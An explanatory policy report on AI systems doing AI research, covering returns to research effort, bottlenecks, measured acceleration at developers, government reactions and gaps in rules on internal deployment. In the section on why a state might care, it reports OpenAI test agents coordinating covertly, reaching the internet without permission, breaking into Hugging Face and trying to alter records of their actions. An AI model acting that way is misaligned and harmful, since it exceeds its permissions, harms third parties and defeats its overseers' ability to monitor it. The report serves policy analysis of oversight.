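# How governments might respond to the prospect of self-improving AI research

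## What is self-improving AI research, and how far has it come?

Self-improving AI research is AI research carried out by AI systems, so that each generation of systems helps build the next. In its complete form, called automated AI research and development (R&D), AI systems would do the research and engineering behind new AI systems with little or no human work. If each new generation then built a better one, the process would be recursive self-improvement. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good called the possible outcome an "intelligence explosion", a term researchers now use for an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less.

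For decades, self-improving AI research was a matter for theorists. By late 2026, the leading AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does. A government that takes the prospect seriously has to decide whether to monitor that research, protect it, take it over, slow it or ban it. The choice depends a good deal on how AI self-improvement works and how strong the evidence for it is.

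### What goes into an AI system

AI progress has three main inputs. Compute is the hardware and the amount of calculation that developers use to make and run AI systems. Algorithms are the methods, which include a model's design, its training procedure and the code that connects the parts. Data is what a model learns from, such as internet text, demonstrations by human experts and, increasingly, examples from other AI models.

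An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, software processes data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. The largest training runs can take three months or more. Inference is running the finished model, as happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question or has an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) fix a program. Much the same hardware can be used for training and inference, so a company that has just trained a model can use its chips to run a large number of copies and have them do AI research.

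AI progress can come from hardware (more chips, or better ones) or from software, which here means algorithms, data and code. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because it can improve faster. Making better chips depends on factories that take years to build, whereas a company can use a better model in the next round of research almost at once. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers.

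### The feedback loop

In the software loop, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research. That workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

AI systems could form a very large research workforce. Chan and colleagues start from the estimate that OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one test of AI research skill, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate holds only if AI systems match human experts at the work and cost about as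 much to run as today's do.

Feedback of this kind isn't new. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. That loop didn't lead to an explosion, but people still did most of the work in it, and their number grew slowly. Automated AI research would differ in how much of the work the product itself takes over. Chan and colleagues argue that at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

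### Returns to research effort

Twice as many researchers rarely make twice the progress, because they duplicate each other's work and the easy discoveries are made first. So whether the loop speeds up or peters out depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Economists express this balance as the returns to research effort, or r. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once and the stock of compute stays about the same.

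If AI does all of the research, doubling the quality of its software also doubles the research effort, because the AI workforce becomes proportionally larger or more capable. If r is above 1, that doubled effort more than doubles software quality again, so the workforce grows by more than it did last time and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is below 1, each round produces a smaller improvement than the last, and progress slows but doesn't necessarily stop.

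Chan and colleagues use an equation common in the economics of innovation, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software quality and E is effective research labor. The exponent λ reflects how much extra progress extra labor brings, and β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. Under full automation, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). In the simple case where λ = 1, doubling the workforce doubles the speed of the work, and each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last.

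At r = 1.5 that factor is about 0.79, so if the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. At r = 0.8 the factor is about 1.19, so the same 12-month doubling is followed by doublings of about 14, 17, 20 and 24 months. An observer could not tell from the first year which of the two paths the world was on.

If the series for r = 1.5 continued forever, software quality would become infinite in a little under five years. That is impossible, because some problems must be solved in sequence and chips run only so fast. At some point r must drop below 1 as software nears physical limits, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. The equation is therefore useful for predicting the initial direction of change, but it is a poor guide to the eventual outcome.

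The main attempt to estimate r is Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI. Its central estimates for three subfields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, all high enough for progress to accelerate. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures and calculate how fast AI progress would become. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months (a recent estimate for training efficiency) and each later one takes about 76% as long as the last, progress would be ten times as fast after roughly a year and a half of full automation, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

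The data behind this are weak, as Ho and Whitfill stress. Their 90% credible intervals, the ranges they think have a 90% chance of containing the true value, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three extend well below 1. At 0.38, the lowest value, each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before, and the loop would die out almost at once. They had to measure research labor by counting the people who publish papers in a field. For language models, they counted people who publish on natural language processing, which leaves out every useful idea from neighboring parts of AI.

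The historical record is also hard to interpret because compute and software improved together. Some methods pay off only at large scale, so part of the apparent return to clever research may really be a return to more chips. If so, the true r would be lower than estimated in a world where compute grows slowly. But most estimates also leave out improvements that come after the main training run, and they treat a more capable system as just more researchers of the same kind, although one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Both simplifications would make the true r higher than estimated. A value above 1 seems plausible, but nobody has yet measured r well.

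### What could hold the loop back

Diminishing returns, the friction that r captures, have a long history outside AI. Computer hardware, farming and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. The simple equation mostly leaves out four other frictions.

A shortage of compute may limit how much automated researchers can speed up progress. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and if a million automated researchers must share the hardware that a few thousand people share now, most of them may be waiting to use it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labor can substitute for research compute. Their two models gave different results. The main question is whether useful experiments have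 to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, Chan and colleagues conclude, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, and more efficient algorithms don't help because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier runs in the same proportion. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, an explosion driven by software alone remains possible. Small experiments already predict some features of large models, but they may miss effects that matter only at scale.

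A shortage of data could also slow AI development. After 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed, which works because a computer can check the answer. Computers can't check most results in biology this way, but they can check some in AI research, where an agent can change a piece of training code and see whether the result improves.

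Tasks that are hard to automate also limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the last tenth at their old speed, the whole would go only ten times as fast, however good the AI became at its share. Theoretical work by Tom Davidson and others, which Chan and colleagues cite, finds that an explosion is possible despite such bottlenecks if automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

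Finally, some processes are slow. A three-month training run limits how often a company can produce a wholly new model, whether people or AI systems do the research. Developers can improve an existing model repeatedly between runs, and more efficient training shortens the runs, but how much either can help is unknown.

### Where the work stood in late 2026

The reported share of AI research work done by AI has risen steeply, but there are fewer figures on how much this speeds up AI progress, and they are harder to interpret.

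At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Code is only part of research, though, and its quantity is a crude measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models), estimated what the eightfold figure implies. In all of Kwa's models, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

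A more informative measure is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which Anthropic puts at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. That is a large rise for five months, but Anthropic measured it itself, and the remaining 74% may well include the tasks that limit the pace of research. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. Yet GPT-6, which OpenAI released that month, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

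Anthropic said in June that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. The company had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that skeptics can read such announcements as business strategy. This was a clear reason for someone outside the company to examine its claims.

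METR did so with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 on internal data and some fifteen interviews. They took no payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Most of the details that follow are in Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

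METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Progress on that index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other versions of the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

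METR guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but calls that judgment substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes an earlier acceleration that came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores improved roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models, although one of the four measures Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration. People developed the reasoning method, so a jump in the trend line does not by itself show that AI research has become self-improving.

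METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers spoke of "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that the details could help other developers go faster. Its public and private accounts had already differed in August that year. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.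 METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached a different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report released with the model of that name in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI R&D. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, and humans remained involved. Then, in a November 29 interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind its growing capabilities.

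The two statements conflict less than they seem to. In that account, recursive self-improvement includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, a much looser meaning than a loop that runs without people. AI can be a real help at many points even though the whole process, from idea to finished model, goes no faster than its slowest stage. The statements were also made some weeks apart, while the tools were changing quickly. Still, a formal assessment deserves more weight than an executive's remark in an interview, and a claim that a company has "achieved" self-improvement is hard to judge without knowing which sense of the term is meant.

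None of these measurements gives a value for r, which describes what happens after full automation. If the pace of progress doubles once while thousands of people are still at work, the loop could later take off or stall. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are probably approaching the level needed for an explosion but have not yet reached it. They also tentatively extrapolate from the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. On that trend, AI would handle research projects of several months by mid-2028.

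### Why a state might care

Even a moderate acceleration could leave society too little time to adapt. AI that brings forward new medicines also brings forward new weapons and disruption at work. Defenses don't all speed up equally, and laws, treaties and courts are among the slow ones. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI might help design either a virus or a vaccine, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into each person. In computer security, defense might keep pace with attack because both are digital.

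Loss of human control is a separate danger, and it depends on whether people or AI systems do the research, as well as on how fast the research goes. People who no longer take part in building AI systems lose the chance to notice faults in them and, in time, the skill to do so. A system with unintended aims could also pass them on to the successors it helps build. A small early example of lost control came in 2026, when OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on hacking tests, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

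Faster progress could also increase the advantage of being ahead. A rival who is six months behind can ordinarily catch up, or at least stay six months behind. If progress accelerates, the same six months could come to mean a gap of several generations of AI systems, perhaps enough for one state to overwhelm another's cyber defenses. Even the expectation of such a gap might tempt the weaker side to threaten or strike first. A company secretly using a far stronger system could also become a problem for its own government, and a leader who could automate the work of soldiers and officials would need fewer people's consent to stay in power.

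The effects might be milder than this suggests. AI could become superhuman in mathematics and programming long before it does in work that requires laboratories, supply chains or permits. Rivals might copy advances quickly enough to keep any lead small, and AI could speed up safety research too. But a government that waits to find out may have only months to act. It also has conflicting reasons for acting, because fear of losing control or moving too fast for society to adapt is a reason to slow the research down, while fear that a rival will get there first is a reason to speed it up.

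## Do governments believe it, and how have they reacted so far?

Writers on AI were predicting how governments would respond to self-improving machines long before any government had to. In 2026, presidents and prime ministers began to take public positions, only some of which those writers had foreseen.

### The early predictions

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought governments could not stop the development of greater-than-human intelligence. At a symposium in March 1993, he predicted that it would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030, and that progress would then become much faster. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he argued that the work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such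 advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

This argument applies to states that act alone. If every state kept to a ban, there would be no "someone else", so the argument is only as strong as the assumption that states can't check on one another. It does explain why a government might never find a good moment to stop, since each step is useful on its own and none is obviously the one to refuse. Vinge also expected the decisive event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, which would leave officials with little evidence to act on.

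Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warned that developers in a race may spend less on safety and refuse to wait for tests of control methods. They suggested strengthening global governance, or favoring a path on which one actor gets far enough ahead to stabilize the world, for example by centralizing control of the technology or monitoring everyone else's use of it. The second option is awkward because every competitor can treat it as a reason to race.

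In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking for a coming intelligence explosion, presumably because hardly anyone believed that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was near. He expected agencies to start monitoring the relevant researchers once respected scientists saw a substantial chance that it was. A government could quickly nationalize any project on its territory that made enough progress, and it might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas. A powerful state might also try to acquire projects abroad through theft, bribery, threats or conquest, and might destroy one that it could not acquire. If international institutions were strong enough by then, states might put the most promising projects under joint control.

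Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, called this politically naive, partly because it assumed that technology companies were not already tied to the national security establishment. If they are, a state can buy from a company, share intelligence with it and pressure it privately, and may see little need to seize it.

According to Bostrom, the difficulty of monitoring depends on the state's goal. If it only wants to track the leading project, watching the few best-funded ones may be enough. If it wants to prevent all such work outside authorized institutions, it has to watch far more people, because many small groups and individuals can make at least some progress. Projects that need a lot of physical equipment are easier to find, but Bostrom thought AI research needed only a personal computer, and some of the theory only pen and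 paper. Capable researchers leave traces, such as papers, conference talks, degrees and contacts with each other. But a secret project could pose as ordinary software development, and only skilled people reading its code could tell the difference, so a state could look closely at only a few suspects.

Part of this is out of date, because the leading projects of 2026 need so much hardware that governments can tell who runs them without spies. It is still hard to find out what happens inside those projects. Even METR's study of Anthropic, which had the company's cooperation, was published with much of its best evidence removed. Small experiments and new methods are harder to track than large machines, much as Bostrom expected.

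Bostrom also gave reasons why a state might miss or ignore the signs. Some breakthroughs are hard to forecast. Bureaucracies can be slow to grasp an unfamiliar idea, especially one that has become politically toxic or associated with hype. Industry might lobby to protect a profitable business, and academics might defend one another against critics. Even good intelligence may fail to persuade a leader. Several physicists had to work hard to get Albert Einstein's name on a letter asking President Roosevelt to look into the atomic bomb, and even after the project had reached its full size, Roosevelt still doubted that the bomb would work.

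Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy listed more options in a 2015 survey of published responses to the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Some responses are technical, such as confining a system or designing it to have safe aims. The options for society are to do nothing, fit AI into existing laws and institutions, regulate the research, enhance human abilities so that people can keep up, or give up the research.

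Governments could regulate AI projects through review boards, which would judge them the way universities judge experiments on people and could supervise them, limit their funding or forbid them. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid research that posed an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson proposed a treaty under which a body of experts would decide when a line of research was worrying enough that states had to regulate or even suspend it. Other writers thought that governments should leave AGI research unregulated and pay for safe designs. The most demanding proposal was worldwide surveillance, perhaps with AI systems as treaty inspectors. Carl Shulman pointed out that such an inspector could have access to a state's secrets but be able to report only violations.

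Sotala and Yampolskiy favored regulation but were unsure which kind would work best. A single uncooperative state could defeat it, and so could researchers who followed the letter of the rules while privately thinking them foolish. Some of the writers they covered thought governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect obvious to everyone. But AGI might then arrive before diplomats could finish a treaty.

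### The American president's position

By September 2026, prominent scientists were giving the kind of warnings that Bostrom thought would make governments act, and the heads of AI companies had joined them. Martin, a former US Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, traces the alarm in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who asked for slower progress. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Martin also points to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, an Anthropic report on users who sought help with biological weapons, and the growing number of people who had seen for themselves what AI could do.

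President Donald Trump called the warnings a "HOAX". He repeated the word on September 19, but also announced an "AI Force", which he compared to the Space Force, the military branch founded in his first term. Nobody explained what the force would do, and a new military branch would require an act of Congress. According to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026), Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and said the government could find the "BAD" in AI using existing criminal and civil law. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, had similarly argued that week that many laws and agencies already deal with AI.

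Some of this is close to what Bostrom feared. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump establishes 'AI Force' to aid in artificial intelligence development* adds that Trump put the alarm about AI on a list of hoaxes that he blamed on the "Radical Left", so the subject had become partisan. But Bostrom pictured an industry that lobbied to play down the danger, whereas the industry's leaders raised the alarm and the president dismissed it. Money may explain some of his reluctance. Martin notes that spending on AI infrastructure could account for as much as 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay, and the president might have made that fall worse by endorsing the warnings.

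The plan had changed by October 4. Companies had signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, and the military-sounding AI Force had become a "Super Intelligence Force", which ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) describes as a task force. It is meant to coordinate the federal government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect Americans and improve their lives. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the name means less than it seems to.

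Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Chen, 2026) treats him as the "AI czar" Trump had promised in September. Bostrom expected intelligence agencies to become involved, and in this sense they have. But he expected them to look for projects close to an intelligence explosion, whereas the main task Trump announced was to keep the United States ahead.

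Trump sounded more cautious on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China. He told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that called for very careful management. He then rejected attempts to control it, though reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while the headline of Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) refers to "robust regulations". The difference matters because a president who opposes only "globalist" regulation could still accept strict American laws. "Globalist" seems more likely to be right, because Hürriyet Daily News prints the surrounding sentences and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI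 regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also describes a rejection of global rules.

In two months, Trump went from calling the fears a hoax to agreeing that some part of AI needed watching. He did not single out AI that builds AI in any of these remarks. Hurrying, as he favors, would make sense for someone who believes that AI is enormously valuable and that losing control of it is not a serious prospect.

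Vinge's claim therefore remains untested, because he imagined governments pressing on despite deadly fear, and the American government was not afraid. His account of competition fits the companies better. Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

### The leaders' Call

Other governments took the warnings more seriously. On September 21 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. The countries include Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control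 call*, Stanciuc (2026) counts 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

The signatories want AI companies to adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory tests before a model's release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask the members of the United Nations to build on existing arrangements and to "explore" creating an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

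The United States and China did not sign, and Stanciuc points out that neither did Britain, France, Japan or India. The most capable models come from American companies, followed by Chinese ones, so the signatories are largely asking for control over companies that answer to other governments. They have some leverage because they can set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, but they have little over a company that keeps a new model to itself and uses it for research.

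Mandatory tests before release have the same weakness. Automated AI research depends on internal deployment, a company's own use of its models, which can begin long before the public gets access. A company could spend months using a model to build the next one before it had to test the first for release. The independent evaluators the signatories requested might cover this period, but only if they could examine models in internal use.

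The capability thresholds that the signatories propose suit self-improving research better than compute thresholds do. A developer who finds a more efficient method can stay below a compute threshold, which is based on the size of a training run or computer cluster. A capability threshold avoids this problem because it depends on what the system can do, however it was developed. The signatories don't specify any capabilities, but states could choose the ability to carry out AI research without human help. Somebody would then have to measure that ability inside the companies, which requires the access and verification that the signatories only want states to explore.

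Even a threshold that worked would only trigger a meeting. If research sped up as much as Chan and colleagues think possible, AI could advance as much as it now does in a year before diplomats had arranged a summit. Such an institution would be useful mainly if it set the threshold well below full automation and states decided in advance what they would do once a system crossed it.

### China, Britain and the European Union

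At the Shenzhen summit, Chinese president Xi Jinping urged China and the United States to cooperate on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The wording is general, but it agrees with earlier official texts. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at the first AI Safety Summit acknowledged that unintended problems of control could create serious risks. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people.

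Beijing has acknowledged in writing, since before the events of 2026, that loss of control is a risk. That doesn't mean it expects an intelligence explosion, since a system can copy itself without improving itself. China also has a reason to want restraint that doesn't depend on fear, because its best models are some months behind the American ones and it would gain from an agreement that slows the leader. American officials can therefore dismiss Xi's appeal as self-interested, even if it is sincere. Bostrom recalls a similar case from 1986, when President Reagan offered to share missile-defense technology with the Soviet Union and Mikhail Gorbachev thought the offer was a ruse.

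A week before Britain hosted the 2023 summit, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that in the most unlikely and extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. His government set up an institute to test advanced models. The current prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September 2026 that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Staying off the leaders' list may make it easier for Burnham to deal with Washington and Beijing, which also stayed off it. But his offer to act as broker reveals little about what Britain wants an agreement to contain, or whether it would apply to research inside companies.

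The European Union's texts are the most specific. The AI Act of 2024 mentions the risk that powerful models might copy themselves or train other models. A 2025 code of practice, written to help developers comply with the Act, includes loss of control among four major risks for developers of the most advanced models to assess. It names self-improvement, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models, as possible sources of that risk. European officials had therefore put the idea into a working document a year before it reached the front pages. The code lists it with deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals and several other hazards, so the drafters gave it no special weight.

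Not all member states have followed the Commission's president. Only eight of the EU's 27 members signed the Call in September, and France, home to Europe's best-known developer of large models, Mistral, was not among them.

### Fear of hacking and fear of self-improvement

Hacking did more to prompt governments to act than self-improvement did, although self-improvement dominated the September debate. The leaders who signed the Call cite AI systems that got around the safeguards in tests, exploited security flaws and gained unauthorized access to real systems. They do not mention self-improvement, though they come close when they cite scientists and executives who warn that AI could develop faster than people's ability to manage the risks. Those warnings had been major news for little more than a week, and they probably affected the Call's timing more than its content.

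Trump's promise to find the "bad" in AI through the courts also suits hacking and other misuse better than self-improvement. Prosecutors can charge someone who breaks into a computer, but automating a company's own research is not a crime. Other American measures had more to do with rivalry. Business Standard reported that, days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips. Automated research needs a great deal of compute, so this could slow it in China, but it does not restrict the same research in America.

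Governments have practical reasons to respond to hacking first. A break-in has a date, a victim and a technical record, and most states already have laws against it and agencies that investigate it. Hacking ability is also easier to measure, because a tester can give a model a protected system and see whether it gets in. Nobody has such a simple test for whether AI is speeding up AI research, and even METR's inside look at Anthropic produced only a rough estimate. A minister will also find it easier to justify a new rule in parliament by pointing to Hugging Face than by discussing the returns to research effort.

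The fears of hacking and self-improvement call for different measures. To limit hacking, a government can require tests before a model's release and control who can use it. To limit self-improvement, it has to know how a company uses its models internally and how quickly each one helps produce the next. A model could pass every hacking test and still do most of a company's research. If it failed, the company might never release it but still use it for research.

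Still, some measures would serve both purposes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests, so a rule requiring tests would not by itself have prevented the incident, but better isolation or closer monitoring of the agents might have. Both would also help a company supervise a large automated research workforce, which could otherwise evade its limits in the same way. The incident reports that the signatories want governments to share could also help if they covered models used internally. Officials who received such reports would be well placed to ask how much of a company's research its AI was doing, a figure the signatories did not request.

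## How can a government see what happens inside an AI company?

Most AI rules follow the pattern of product safety law, in which a company's responsibility for a product begins at release. Automated research doesn't fit that pattern because the company itself is the first to use the AI, possibly months before any release.

### Why internal use is hard to see

When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, so a regulator learns a lot even if the company discloses nothing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only inside the company produces none of these signals. Such a model may also be riskier. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to change experimental code or start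 a training run, which a customer's chatbot cannot do.

An internal model can change daily, whereas a released one stays much the same from one version to the next because customers depend on it. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then trains a little further every day in February, while engineers connect it to more tools. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to attract attention. A rule that applies on the day of "deployment" may never take effect, because such a system might have no clear deployment date.

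Regulators also need information about a company's system to show that a law covers it, but they usually have to show that the law covers it before they can demand the information. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but the ban would apply only when the model left the company, so a developer could break the rules with an internal research system for years. In practice, officials know who the leading developers are, but not which models those companies run internally or what they use them for.

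### What California, New York and Europe require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December. Their provisions on internal use are nearly identical, and Kwon and Casper consider them the most explicit of those they compared. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and require developers to publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model.

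Large developers have separate duties for models they use internally. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review their assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

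Each state has a tool the other lacks. New York makes large developers register, so officials at least have a list of them. California protects employees who work on these risks when they report a danger, and it requires companies to give them an anonymous way to report. These protections could matter more than the list, since insiders may be the only people who can tell that a summary is false.

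Neither law defines "extensively", so a company whose AI agents run a tenth or half of its experiments can decide for itself whether the word applies. The company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. The states receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law gives them a way to verify the summaries.

The laws also don't specifically require companies to report on automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. AI's share of a company's research could rise from a tenth to a half between two quarterly summaries, and an official who read both might not notice.

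European law reaches further, at least on paper. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and its main research exemption applies only to systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that AI used to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. The code of practice requires companies that sign it to assess the gravest risks throughout a model's life, and to update their reports when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has more tools or more inference compute. This requirement suits automated research well, because more tools and more compute both make a research agent more powerful. But the company decides which changes are material, and it could treat each of many small changes as too minor to report.

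The Act is weaker on what companies must tell the regulator. A company must submit a detailed report on a model, with test results, when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model used only internally, officials mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and learn more only after a serious incident. This is uncertain, because an explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which would describe most research agents. On that reading, companies might have to submit detailed reports on internal models too. Nobody had tested this reading when Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026.

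### What Washington has asked for

The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order is mostly about hacking. It directs federal agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for developing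 or releasing a model.

The order would reveal little about automated research, because its classified tests measure only hacking ability. The 30 days of access also end with a release, so they never begin for a model the company shares with nobody. Developers can ask for a ruling on a model still under development, and officials with a month's access could test it on research tasks as well as hacking. That would show them the model's abilities but little about how the company is already using it.

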